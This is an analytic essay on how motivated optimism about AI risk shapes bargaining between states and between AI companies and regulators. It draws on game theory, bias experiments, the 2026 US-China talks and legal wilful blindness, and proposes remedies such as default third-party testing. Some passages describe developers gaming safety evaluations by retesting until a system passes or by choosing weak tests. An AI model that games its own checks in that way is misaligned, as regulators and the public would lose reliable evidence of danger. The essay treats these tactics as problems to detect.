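To get more than voluntary promises from each other, governments have to bargain over who slows down, who admits inspectors and who pays. In the five-actor example, an actor that underestimated the danger turned down a rule that would have benefited it. But if the others want an agreement badly enough, they may offer better terms to whoever seems least interested. A government whose officials sincerely think AI is fairly safe might then get the same protection as everyone else while contributing less than its share.

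### Tying one's own hands

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in a 1956 essay that a bargainer can gain by giving up the freedom to concede. In one of his examples, a buyer who values a house at $20,000 makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party not to pay more than $16,000 for it. With the forfeited $5,000, a price of $17,000 would cost the buyer $22,000, so a seller who knows about the bet has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale. If the seller doesn't know about the bet, it doesn't help the buyer. If both sides make binding commitments that are incompatible, they can't make a deal.

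A sincere belief can have the same effect as the bet. A government that thinks a treaty is worth little will reject one with demanding terms, and it doesn't have to pretend that it would.

The biologist Robert Trivers proposed in 1976 that people deceive themselves to deceive others better, which might explain why they come to hold such beliefs. Liars have to remember the truth while hiding it, and they may give themselves away by looking nervous or contradicting themselves. People who believe what they say avoid both problems, and if they turn out to be wrong, others may forgive them more easily than they would forgive a liar.

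### Two states and one safety programme

If a joint safety programme costs 10 and is worth 8 to each of two states, A and B, their combined net gain is 16 − 10 = 6. If they split that net gain equally, each pays 5 and nets 3.

Now suppose A sincerely believes the programme is worth only 4 to it, and B can see this. The gain to share appears to be 4 + 8 − 10 = 2, or 1 each, so A pays 3 and B pays 7. But the programme is really worth 8 to A, so A nets 5 while B nets 1. If each state believes the programme is worth only 4 to it, the total value seems to be 8, which is less than the cost of 10, so they don't go ahead.

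| | B is accurate | B is an optimist |
|---|---|---|
| **A is accurate** | A nets 3, B nets 3 | A nets 1, B nets 5 |
| **A is an optimist** | A nets 5, B nets 1 | Both net 0 |

Game theorists call this a game of chicken, after a contest in which two drivers race toward each other and the first to swerve loses. Optimism about AI nets 5 instead of 3 against an opponent with accurate beliefs, but 0 instead of 1 against another optimist. Stubbornness therefore helps only if the other side gives way, whereas in the five-actor example, when the probability of danger was 0.10, holding back was the selfish choice whatever the others did.

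If many pairs of states played this game and the more successful type kept spreading, optimists would eventually make up two thirds of all states. Four in nine negotiations would then fail, and both types would net about 1.7 on average, compared with 3 if every state were accurate.

Smaller errors are less destructive. Each unit by which a state underestimates the programme's value reduces its payment by half a unit, as long as the two states' estimates add up to at least 10. If both put the value at 5, each pays 5 and nets 3, just as two accurate states would. However, neither expects to gain, so if the cost rose from 10 to 11, they would abandon a programme that is actually worth 16.

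A's optimism also affects its decisions outside the negotiation. Suppose it leads A to skip a domestic safety effort that would have netted it another 3. A is then worse off by 1 overall, despite the 2 it won from B.

### Plaintiffs and defendants who read the same file

*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995) examines why so many disputes end in court when settling is cheaper. It cites a study of asbestos lawsuits in which plaintiffs received 37 cents of every dollar the two sides spent.

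In the experiment, pairs of students played the plaintiff and the defendant in a motorcyclist's $100,000 lawsuit over a collision with a car. Everyone read the same case file, predicted what a real judge had awarded, with a bonus for accuracy, and said what settlement would be fair. The pairs then had half an hour to settle while their legal costs rose. If they failed, the judge's award applied. Some pairs learned which side they were on before they read the file, and others only after they had read it and written down their predictions.

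When students learned their roles before reading the evidence, plaintiffs predicted awards about $18,600 higher than defendants did, and 28 percent of pairs failed to settle. When they learned their roles afterwards, the gap was about $6,900 and 6 percent of pairs failed to settle. The roles were assigned at random, so they must have changed how students read the evidence. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, attribute the bias to selective evaluation of information and note that debiasing the bargainers can reduce failures to settle.

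In each pair, both students learned their roles at the same stage, so the experiment compares only the two cells of the table where both sides are alike. The result fits those cells: two biased parties miss deals that two less biased parties would have made. The experiment didn't test whether a biased bargainer would have got more out of an unbiased one.

Babcock and Loewenstein also describe real pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Each side tended to compare its district with others whose salaries supported its case, and strikes were more common where the two sides' comparisons were further apart. This evidence is observational, and some negotiators may have named convenient districts tactically, without believing the comparison. Governments have even more freedom to choose comparisons when they discuss AI, since one can compare it to nuclear weapons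 and another to electricity.

### Persuaders who convince themselves

Trivers claims that wanting to persuade others makes people more confident, and that confident people are more persuasive. *Deception and Self-Deception* (Schwardmann and van der Weele 2016, final version 2019) tested both claims. Participants took a difficult test. Half then learned that they could earn money by convincing other people, face to face, that they had done well. Before those meetings, all participants privately estimated their own performance.

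In the 2016 draft, participants who expected to persuade someone were 50 percent more overconfident than the rest and responded less to objective feedback. The feedback was partly random, so some people became more confident through luck alone. They were then more persuasive, which suggests that the confidence itself helped.

Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) also found both effects. When participants could gather information about how they had done, those who expected to persuade others searched in ways more likely to bring good news. The study was not independent of the theory's developers, because William von Hippel, who had developed it with Trivers, was on the team.

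Participants in these experiments made claims about their own ability, which listeners had little means of checking. China has its own AI researchers and evidence, so a confident American is unlikely to talk its officials out of thinking that AI is dangerous. At most, the American could convince them that the United States won't give up much to reduce the danger. None of these experiments measured whether confident people got a larger share of a joint gain.

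Diplomats also differ from these participants because they argue for positions that somebody else chose, as competitive debaters do. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) studied experienced debaters at international competitions, where organisers randomly assigned them to argue for or against a topical motion. Debaters shifted their factual beliefs toward the side they had to defend and became more confident in its position. The effects were smaller than in laboratory studies, but they persisted after an hour of hearing the other side's arguments. Paying ten times as much for accurate answers did not remove them either. Larger rewards similarly failed to reduce wishful thinking in most of Engelmann and colleagues' experiments.

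A government might therefore play down AI risk as a tactic and end up with a delegation that sincerely believes the risk is low. Its officials could then bring that belief home and use it to judge domestic policy, where it has no bargaining value and can only do harm. Debaters argue a motion for only an afternoon, though, while a diplomat may defend one position for years. That could entrench the belief, but diplomats also get confidential briefings that could correct it.

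### When toughness survives

Heifetz and Segev (2004), in *The evolutionary role of toughness in bargaining*, offer an explanation for why bias persists even though it ruins many deals. People in their model meet at random to bargain, and biases that bring better results become more common. Opponents who can see that someone is tough adjust to it, which may leave the tough bargainer better off than an unbiased one. For an important class of bargaining procedures, they show that everyone in the population ends up moderately tough. Similarly, in the two-state example, a little optimism lowers a state's payment, but too much on both sides prevents the programme from going ahead.

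The rules of the negotiation also matter. *On the evolutionary stability of 'tough' bargaining behaviour* (2003) examines the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Responders who insist on rejecting low offers die out unless the proposer can directly observe their commitment. But toughness survives in a two-stage version of a game in which both players make demands, even though it may waste almost everything they could have shared. So a bias can persist because it helps one bargainer against another, while making bargainers as a whole much poorer.

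Evolution of this kind is a poor description of diplomacy. The United States and China negotiate with each other repeatedly, not with a series of strangers, and a state that loses by being stubborn doesn't disappear. More realistically, a leader who once got good terms by being stubborn tries it again or appoints stubborn negotiators.

### The US–China talks of September and November 2026

President Trump hosted Xi Jinping, China's president, in Washington in late September. Ten days before their talks, Trump wrote that AI "destroying Humanity" was a "HOAX", according to Geo News' *Trump rejects AI guardrails, calls fears of humanity's imminent extinction 'hoax'* (2026). The day before Trump's post, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that AI endangered his country's national security. Judging by these statements, an optimist was about to meet a worried opponent, which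 is the situation where, under the theory, optimism should win better terms.

On the day of the talks, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). Xi said in his opening remarks that people should always keep AI under their control. The two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to open a channel for communicating about serious incidents. Berkowitz points out that nobody had explained which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

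The White House announced that both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese government's version of the same agreement, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes, calls it AI.

Three days after those announcements, Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because doing so would hurt American companies (KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*). When the two met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global AI rules and Xi called for their countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in any military decision that uses AI. Neither side has explained how this will work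 (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

Nothing public suggests that Trump's posture won the United States better terms. Neither government has announced a limit on how fast it will develop AI, and a dialogue and a hotline require little from either of them. They do not seem to have started bargaining over anything expensive, such as the programme that costs 10, although they may have discussed more in private.

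Their beliefs are just as hard to establish. Trump may sincerely think that AI cannot destroy humanity. He may also have been bargaining with Xi, or talking to American voters before the November midterm elections, since his September post came during a public backlash against AI and an attack on Anthropic's chief executive. After the summit he cited harm to American companies, which would be a reason to refuse an agreement even if he thought the danger was real. And someone can dismiss the risk of extinction and still worry about weapons that fire without human approval, so the November understanding doesn't contradict the September post.

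Xi's concern is no easier to interpret. Whatever it thinks of the danger, a country that is behind in AI gains if the leading country slows down. Bessent said that China was probably "many years behind" in building its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Chinese officials may therefore have a motive to exaggerate the risk or to believe in it too readily. Chen's warning also concerned foreign powers using AI against China, which is a different fear from losing control of the technology.

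Trump's view of what China would do is the clearest candidate for a convenient belief. Before the summit, he said Xi had announced that China would do "absolutely nothing to stand in the way of AI". If so, American restraint would be pointless. Xi's remarks in Washington about a responsibility to manage AI suggest otherwise, but a speech doesn't itself slow AI development, and Trump may be right to discount it.

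Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, gave a simpler explanation that requires no false beliefs on either side in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). The United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe, but they also value AI as a means of competing, which makes it hard for them to take strong action together.

### Why the other side has to believe it

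In the two-state example, B could see what A believed. Suppose instead that A says the programme is worth only 4 to it, and B has to guess whether A means it. B can offer to pay 7, which A will accept either way, leaving B with a net gain of 1. If B instead insists that each state pay 5, a bluffing A would accept, leaving B with 3, but a sincere A would refuse to pay 5 for something it values at 4, leaving both with nothing.

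If B thinks there is a probability *s* that A is sincere, insisting is worth 3 × (1 − *s*) to B on average. Giving way is worth 1, so B should give way only if *s* is above two thirds. If B wrongly suspects a bluff and insists, A gets 0, so a sincere optimist whom B doesn't believe does worse than a state with accurate beliefs.

One person can convince another by sounding sure, as participants did in Schwardmann and van der Weele's experiment. This is harder for a large government, because its rivals also hear from everyone who disagrees. On 23 September, the day before Trump and Xi met for talks, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the UN Security Council on the risks of AI. Any Chinese official who wondered whether Americans think the technology is safe could listen to the Americans who build it. Trump's administration had also been testing new models for dangerous abilities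 since the spring. His officials disagree in public about related matters too. Bessent voiced differences with the commerce secretary over selling AI chips to China, then played them down in November.

Dissent matters less when one person makes the decision. If everyone knows that the president will reject an expensive treaty, officials who want one can truthfully tell the other side that they cannot concede more. Schelling saw that negotiators can benefit when a superior or the public restricts what they can agree to. Only the president's belief then has to be convincing, and worried experts in the delegation may even help, because they have no reason to exaggerate his stubbornness.

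But a belief commits a bargainer less firmly than Schelling's bet does. The buyer would forfeit the $5,000 whatever they later learned about the house, whereas new evidence can change a president's mind, as Claude Mythos seems to have changed American policy in 2026. So besides paying 7 or risking a failed deal, B has a third option, which is to try to show A that the programme is worth 8. Success would raise B's gain from 1 to 3, so B should be willing to spend up to 2 on the attempt, for instance by sharing secret test results or reports of accidents. The new incident channel could carry such evidence between Washington and Beijing, but officials in either capital would have to decide how far to trust it, knowing that the rival who sent it would benefit from their alarm.

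## Can motivated optimism be told apart from bluffing and from honest disagreement?

A government that bargains with an optimist wants to know whether the optimist means it. Regulators and investors have the same problem when an AI company tells them a risk is low. They may also wonder whether its executives would think so if they had nothing to lose. These questions don't always have a yes-or-no answer.

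### Self-deception without a lie

On the traditional account, people who deceive themselves know the truth and deliberately get themselves to believe the opposite, much as a liar deceives someone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) explains that this is puzzling because such a person would have to believe and disbelieve the same thing at once, and fall for a trick while knowing how it works.

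The philosopher Alfred Mele avoids both puzzles with an account of self-deception that doesn't require lying to oneself. In *When Are We Self-Deceived?* (2012), he says people deceive themselves if they hold a false belief because their wishes biased how they treated the evidence, and the evidence they have points the other way. In one of his examples, an academic reads the criticisms that led a journal to reject his paper. He hopes the rejection was a mistake, and decides that the referees misunderstood two complex points. A few days later he rereads everything more impartially and sees that they were right. He didn't know this when he first dismissed their criticisms, so he wasn't hiding the truth from himself.

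On Mele's account, people can be self-deceived even when the evidence they have supports their false belief, because they may have gathered that evidence selectively. His requirement that the belief be false is harder to apply to AI, because nobody yet knows whether the optimists are wrong. At most, we could show that a wish had biased their reasoning.

A bluff can also turn into a sincere belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an official who destroys the records of a crime and writes false diary entries. When investigators arrive a year later, the official has forgotten this, reads the diary and sincerely believes he or she is innocent. An AI company could come to believe its own bluff without anyone forgetting, if the people who wrote a misleading safety report left and their successors relied on it.

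Some people half-believe what they say. The philosopher H. H. Price suggested in his Gifford Lectures that saying so is sometimes more accurate and more charitable than saying "He does not really believe what he says he believes". He distinguished half-belief from believing something with low confidence. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel describes people who sincerely say that all races are equally intelligent but tend to act as if they weren't. He argues that it isn't quite right to say either that they believe it or that they don't. An AI executive might likewise put the risk of extinction at 20 percent in an interview, then set budgets and launch dates as if it were close to zero. That executive may have no single real estimate for an investigator to uncover. Or they may fully believe the 20 percent and think the risk is worth taking.

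### Wilful blindness in law

Courts have to decide what counts as knowledge, because many laws apply only to people who acted knowingly. The US Supreme Court did this in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a case about deep fryers. According to the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, Pentalpha, a Hong Kong company, bought a fryer made by its rival SEB and copied all but the cosmetic features. The fryer had no American patent markings because Pentalpha bought it in Hong Kong. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him that its product was a copy, and he didn't find SEB's patent.

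Pentalpha argued that it had not known about the patent. The court ruled against it eight to one, holding that wilful blindness counts as knowledge. A defendant is wilfully blind if they believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The court rejected a lower court's weaker test, which required only that the defendant disregard a known risk. The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) notes that the ruling could affect every federal criminal case that depends on what a defendant knew.

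The court also contrasted wilful blindness with recklessness and negligence. The last column of the table applies its distinctions to AI.

| State of mind | What the defendant believed | Closest case in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Knew the fact | A company that hides a failed safety test |
| Wilful blindness | Thought the fact highly probable and avoided confirming it | An executive who is almost sure a safeguard is broken and forbids staff to check |
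| Recklessness | Knew of a substantial and unjustified risk | A knowing free-rider |
| Negligence | Should have known of such a risk but didn't | A sincere free-rider |

A sincere free-rider is therefore not wilfully blind in the legal sense, because executives who have convinced themselves that a system is safe do not believe that danger is highly probable. In the five-actor example, an actor who puts the probability of danger at 0.03 and deliberately skips a free test has avoided the truth, but lacks the suspicion that the court requires. Even the 10 to 25 percent that Amodei gave in 2023 might not count as a high probability, although it could easily count as a substantial risk.

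### Five tests

Outsiders can look for several kinds of evidence about whether an optimist is bluffing, motivated or simply unconvinced. The table shows what we would expect in each case.

| Test | Bluffing | Motivated belief | Honest disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private forecast, with a reward for accuracy | Differs from public statements | Matches them | Matches them |
| Personal bets | Contradict public statements | Fit them | Fit them |
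| The stakes change but the evidence doesn't | Only public statements change | Private beliefs change too | Neither changes |
| Search for evidence | Thorough, but kept secret | Tougher on unwelcome results | Equally tough on all results |
| Views after leaving | Reveals a view held all along | Changes once the stake is gone | Stays the same |

Private forecasts and personal bets can expose a bluff, but they can't distinguish motivated belief from honest disagreement, because both are sincere.

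To reward accuracy, researchers could ask executives for confidential forecasts and pay each of them

payment = *K*[1 − (*f* − *x*)²]

where *f* is the forecast probability, *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and *K* is the largest possible payment. People expect to earn the most under this rule by reporting what they really think. Nobody could collect on a forecast of extinction, so the question would have to be about something nearer, such as whether outside auditors will find a serious fault in a model within a year.

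Suppose an executive privately thinks the chance is 30 percent but reports 3 percent. The expected loss from misreporting is *K* × 0.27², or about $7,300 if *K* is $100,000. That is too little to make someone with a fortune in shares report honestly if they fear the forecast might leak, so guaranteed anonymity may matter more than the money. A forecast that stays low despite the reward may still be motivated, since wishful thinking often persists despite such rewards.

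### Mortgage managers and their own homes

The best example of a test based on personal bets comes from the American housing bubble. After the crash, many people suspected that the bankers who packaged mortgages into securities had known it was coming. Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, checked what these bankers had done with their own money. They took 400 mid-level managers from the attendance list of a 2006 industry conference and traced their home purchases and sales through public records. For comparison, they did the same for 400 financial analysts who covered companies other than homebuilders and 400 lawyers who did not specialise in property.

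Managers who knew about the bubble should have avoided buying homes, but in 2005 they bought 12.1 second homes or more expensive replacements per 100 homeowners, compared with 7.0 for the analysts and 8.2 for the lawyers. After adjustments for age and for already owning several homes, the gap with the analysts was statistically significant, but the gap with the lawyers wasn't. There was also little sign that the managers had sold early. Measured against keeping the homes each group owned in 2000, the managers' trading did 2.7 percentage points worse than the analysts' over the following decade.

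Managers at firms that sold mortgage securities were the most likely to be bluffing. Their trading did about 6 points worse than that of managers at firms that bought the securities.

The managers' incomes had risen faster than the analysts', so they may simply have had more to spend. But if they had known the boom would end, they should have bought cheaper homes relative to their income, and Cheng and colleagues found little sign of that. The managers also borrowed about the same share of the price as the other groups, so they weren't leaving more of the risk to their lenders.

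This is good evidence that the average manager was sincere, though some may have protected themselves with investments that don't appear in property records. It is much weaker evidence about chief executives, whom the study didn't cover, and it doesn't explain why the managers were wrong. Cheng and colleagues point out that the managers' bonuses may have distorted their beliefs, but also that someone who weighed all the available information rationally might have missed the bubble. In a preliminary draft, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2012) reported that property lawyers, who also understood housing, had done better than the managers. This would suggest that people with less at stake could judge better, but the published paper doesn't include the comparison.

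A similar test is hard to design for AI. Someone who expects house prices to fall can sell, but nobody can buy an asset that pays out after human extinction. An engineer who expected extinction might stop saving for retirement, but one who puts the risk at 20 percent still has an 80 percent chance of needing a pension. Selling company shares reveals little about how dangerous the engineer thinks AI is, since they may expect lower profits or want to diversify.

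### Changing stakes, searching for evidence and leaving

A study of caffeine consumers shows how to look for a motive behind a belief. In an experiment described in *Real Self-Deception* (Mele 1998), Ziva Kunda gave 161 students an article claiming that caffeine could cause a serious breast disease in women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little. Men, whom the article did not threaten, showed no such pattern. When the article described a milder hazard, the women who consumed a lot were as convinced as the rest. Kunda couldn't assign caffeine habits at random, but if those women had doubted the first article because they knew more about caffeine, they should have doubted the milder one too.

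A new law could create similar conditions in AI. Suppose it imposes expensive safety rules on companies above a certain size, and there are two similar companies, one just above the limit and one just below it. Their staff read the same research. If the regulated company's engineers privately start to find that research less convincing, as solution aversion would predict, the expense is the most likely cause. If only the company's press releases change, it is probably bluffing.

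Records of past tests may show whether a company treats good and bad news alike. Mele describes a campaign worker who hopes that her candidate isn't sexist, so she studies his voting record for reassuring signs and asks people in her own office about him. A developer can do something similar by repeating a test when the result is worrying and stopping when it is reassuring. Suppose a test wrongly clears a dangerous system 30 percent of the time. A developer that allows itself up to three independent attempts has a 66 percent chance of clearing the system. Repeating a test after a surprising result is good practice, so retests suggest bias only if the company doesn't also repeat tests that come out surprisingly well. A bluffing company would want accurate results for its own use, and would hide them.

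People who leave a company lose some of their reasons to defend it. If an engineer's view changes in the year after leaving, without any new evidence, the job may have been influencing it. A former bluffer, by contrast, should have old messages or notes showing that they were worried all along. But many people resign because they have already changed their minds, and leavers may keep their shares or join an organisation that rewards the opposite opinion. The most informative leavers would be those who left for unrelated reasons, such as illness or a partner's new job, and who sold their shares.

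### The charge against AI developers, and the reply

Nobody has published the results of such tests on AI developers, but critics already suspect these developers of motivated reasoning. Bengio and colleagues suggest that it "may also be at play" in the race to build superintelligent agents, alongside commercial and military competition. The motives they mention are money, power and the wish to see oneself as doing good. They cite general research on motivated reasoning but no evidence about particular developers. Häggström, who offers his own explanations for the race, calls speculation about other people's psychology "fraught and potentially uncharitable", but thinks it necessary because the leaders of these companies are so powerful.

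Worried researchers have motives too. Some depend on grants for studying the danger, and their reputations and friendships may also be at stake. Companies can also profit from talk of danger if it makes their products seem powerful or leads to rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. If everyone's opinions were reversed, we could explain them equally well by pointing to their interests, so showing that someone has an interest explains very little about why they hold their opinion.

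People can even have a motive to believe something they hope is false. Mele gives the example of a jealous husband who decides on thin evidence that his wife is having an affair. He draws on a theory that people demand less evidence for a belief when they dread wrongly rejecting it more than wrongly accepting it, and this husband may dread being fooled more than wrongly suspecting her. A safety researcher who dreads missing a catastrophe could likewise be too easily convinced of the danger, even without caring about grants or status.

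However, the motives on the two sides needn't be equally strong. Many worried researchers are enthusiastic about technology and would be delighted to conclude that advanced AI is safe to build. An engineer may also hold millions of dollars in shares, while few researchers at charities do. It is fair to apply the same tests to both sides. If safety researchers became less worried after moving to an unrelated field, that would count against their earlier estimates in the same way.

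### Do stakes explain the gap?

The Forecasting Research Institute brought sceptics and worried experts together to find out why they disagreed about AI risk. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, and not AI developers, so it is hard to blame their low estimates on a stake in AI companies. They may have had other reasons to defend their views, though, such as pride in their past forecasts. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) note in *Why They Disagree* that months of structured discussion between opposing experts produced little agreement.

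Koçak and colleagues used language models to break down the arguments that guests made on a popular podcast. On extinction, the guests disagreed mainly about forecasts and what causes what. For instance, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both consider extinction unacceptable but disagree about how quickly AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures. Reasonable people can differ on such questions, but the evidence is ambiguous, which also makes it easier for a motive to affect the answer. Koçak and colleagues make no claim about why the guests argued as they did.

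### A motive doesn't make a belief false

Mele points out that biased reasoning sometimes leads to a true belief. A developer might think its model is safe only because it wants to sell the model, and the model might still be safe. Discovering the motive should make us rely less on the developer's opinion, but it doesn't show that the model is unsafe.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that we think a system has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous before we ask an expert. An unbiased expert flags 80 percent of dangerous systems as dangerous and wrongly flags 10 percent of safe ones. An expert with a motive to reassure us flags only 20 percent of dangerous systems and 1 percent of safe ones. The table shows what we should believe after hearing from each.

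| The expert's verdict | Chance of danger if the expert is unbiased | Chance of danger if the expert wants to reassure us |
|---|---|---|
| "Safe" | 2.4% | 8.2% |
| "Dangerous" | 47% | 69% |

Reassurance from an expert motivated to be optimistic is weak evidence of safety, but it still doesn't raise the chance of danger above the original 10 percent. A warning from that expert is stronger evidence than one from an unbiased expert, because the motivated expert would rarely give one without a strong reason. On these assumptions, warnings from staff at Anthropic and OpenAI deserve extra weight. If the staff or their employers gain from talk of danger, though, their warnings deserve less weight and their reassurances more. An outsider who can't tell whether the experts are motivated to exaggerate the danger or play it down has to judge the arguments and test results directly.

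## What works when beliefs follow interests?

Better information should correct an honest mistake about AI risk, but someone who doesn't want to know can avoid reading a report or explain away its findings. Remedies for sincere free-riding therefore have to reduce what people gain by avoiding or misreading evidence, or give them fewer chances to do so.

### Why more information may fail

Extra information can make biased people more biased, because it gives them more evidence to choose from. Thompson and Loewenstein's *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (1992) studied negotiators who faced a costly strike if they failed to agree. Those with more background information made more self-serving judgments about what was fair. A long risk report could give both an AI company's managers and its critics support for whatever they already think.

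Warning people about the bias doesn't seem to help either. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports that telling participants in a mock lawsuit about self-serving bias changed neither the bias nor the settlement rate. Participants expected their opponents to be biased but thought they themselves were immune.

Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, randomly assigned 391 law students to argue one side of an insider-trading case or to act as judge. Over half of those arguing for the government predicted that it would win, compared with under a fifth of those arguing against it. In some classes, half the students were reminded before predicting that they were now giving a neutral opinion, but the reminder had no detectable effect. Spamann adds that such bias outlasted the role in other research, so it may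 not come from a wish to win. If it doesn't, removing the motive might not remove the bias.

Moral appeals can drive people away. Vu and Molho describe shoppers who avoided a mall entrance where they could see fundraisers, and people who recycled less when the machine offered to donate their deposit to charity. An AI company's staff might likewise avoid colleagues who repeatedly warn them.

### Listing the weaknesses in one's own case

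Babcock and colleagues did find a method that worked. They paired 98 business students as plaintiff and defendant in the motorcyclist's lawsuit from the earlier bargaining experiment. Everyone read the case file. Half the pairs then also read that disputants often overlook the weaknesses in their own case, and each student in those pairs privately listed the weaknesses in theirs. All the students then predicted the judge's award and tried to settle under the same rules.

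| | No list (26 pairs) | Listed own weaknesses (23 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Plaintiff's predicted award minus defendant's | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Average legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |

The experiment was small, and the instructions may have hinted at the desired answer. *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* (Stark and Milyavsky, 2019) reports that the instructions also told students that plaintiffs' estimates were typically $20,000 higher than defendants'.

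Stark and Milyavsky gave an updated version of the case, with less suggestive instructions, to 468 law students acting as the parties' lawyers. Among students who did not list weaknesses, plaintiffs' lawyers predicted awards $8,172 higher than defendants' lawyers did. Listing weaknesses eliminated that gap. But the two sides' views of a fair settlement differed by $16,351 without the list and $15,684 with it. The exercise might therefore bring two governments' estimates of AI risk closer together without narrowing their disagreement over who should pay to reduce it.

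Listing reasons they might fail did not make practising lawyers less confident. Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010), in *Insightful or Wishful*, asked 481 American lawyers to state a minimum goal for a real case and their chance of achieving it. Of these, 212 first had to give reasons why they might fail, though 18 would not name any. Both groups put their chances at 64.3 percent on average, and about 57 percent of all the lawyers achieved their goal. Lawyers with more than ten years' experience were no better at predicting. Executives who have spent years on an AI model are more like these lawyers than like students who first saw the case that day, so asking them to list the model's weaknesses is worth trying but probably won't change their minds.

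### Rewards for accuracy and accountability

Paying people to be accurate has mostly failed to reduce bias. Stark and Milyavsky cite an experiment in which students took the role of prosecution or defence, and offering them €100 for correctly predicting the court's ruling did not reduce their bias. Larger rewards also failed with the debaters and in most of the experiments on wishful thinking.

Accountability, or having to answer to others for one's judgments, has slightly better support, though it is indirect. Stark and Milyavsky found more bias among students who strongly preferred clear answers over ambiguity, and they cite research in which accountability weakened that preference. They did not test whether accountability reduces the bias itself.

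Being watched has little effect on generosity. Vu and Molho cite a meta-analysis of 117 studies that found a small positive effect, and a 20-country experiment in which publishing people's decisions online made almost no difference. Being watched can also make people avoid the decision. In one game, 40 percent of participants took $9 and left instead of dividing $10 with someone who would then have learned about the game. When the other person wouldn't find out either way, almost nobody left.

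Accountability can also reward ignorance, since people who chose not to know can escape some of the blame, as Grossman and Hua note. A regulator should therefore ask both whether executives knew about a danger and what they did to look for it.

### Making safety effort cheaper

If people deny a danger because admitting it would hurt their interests, reducing that harm should weaken the denial. The experiments on hidden payoffs and on solution aversion both suggest this, although attempts to extend the solution-aversion finding have had mixed results.

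Safety measures that took fewer resources would help even if nobody's beliefs changed. In the five-actor example, a safety effort returns 10*p* to the actor who makes it and 50*p* to the group, where *p* is the probability of danger. The table shows how high *p* must be for the effort to be worthwhile.

| | Worthwhile for the actor above | Worthwhile for the group above |
|---|---|---|
| The actor pays the full 2 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
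| All five share the 2 equally | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| The actor pays, but the cost falls to 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Sharing the cost solves the ordinary free-rider problem, because each actor then pays the same fraction of the cost as it receives of the benefit. It doesn't win over a sincere sceptic who puts *p* at 0.03, because the sceptic would pay 0.4 for a return of 0.3. But if the cost fell to 0.5, the sceptic would pay 0.5 and receive 1.5 under a rule binding all five actors, so it should sign without having to admit it was wrong.

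Governments could reduce the cost of safety by funding research and testing tools that every developer can use. A delay hurts each company less if its rivals delay too, because it doesn't fall behind them. But companies might choose safety measures because they are cheap rather than effective, or spend the savings on building faster.

### Testing unless somebody objects

The experiments on defaults found that far fewer people stay ignorant when they have to ask not to see the information. Seeing it can also change what they do. Vu and Molho describe people who avoided witnessing unfair treatment so that they wouldn't have to punish it, but who were inclined to punish it when they had to watch.

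For AI, testing by default would mean that tests run on a fixed schedule and the results go automatically to the company's board and a regulator. California's SB 53 does part of this. It requires reports on internal use every three months, according to METR (2026), but developers still choose most of their own tests.

That choice can undo the remedy. Suppose one system in ten is dangerous and a test never gives a false alarm. If the test catches 90 percent of dangerous systems, 91 percent of all systems will pass. If it catches only 20 percent, 98 percent will pass. The two pass rates look similar to an outsider, but the weaker test lets through eight times as many dangerous systems.

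Testers with no stake in the result have no reason to prefer the weaker test. They also need a neutral role. In Spamann's study, students became biased within 40 minutes of being told which side to argue, while students who played judges made predictions that fell between those of the two sides. Someone hired to help a company make its case for release may start to believe that case even on a fixed salary. A regulator could avoid this by choosing the testers and letting them choose the tests, though it would have to check that they had no interest in finding danger either.

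### Deciding in advance what a result will mean

People who have seen a disappointing result can decide that it wasn't so bad. When Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues contacted the lawyers after their cases had ended, 66 percent said they had achieved their minimum goal, but only 57 percent had achieved the goal they originally stated. Two thirds of those who fell short were pleased with the outcome. The researchers could detect the discrepancy only because they had recorded the goals in advance.

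A developer could similarly write down, before testing a model, which results would delay its release and for how long. For example, it might promise a three-month delay if outside testers get past its biological-weapons safeguards in more than two of 100 attempts. Someone outside the company should keep the record, since the lawyers misremembered despite their own earlier statements.

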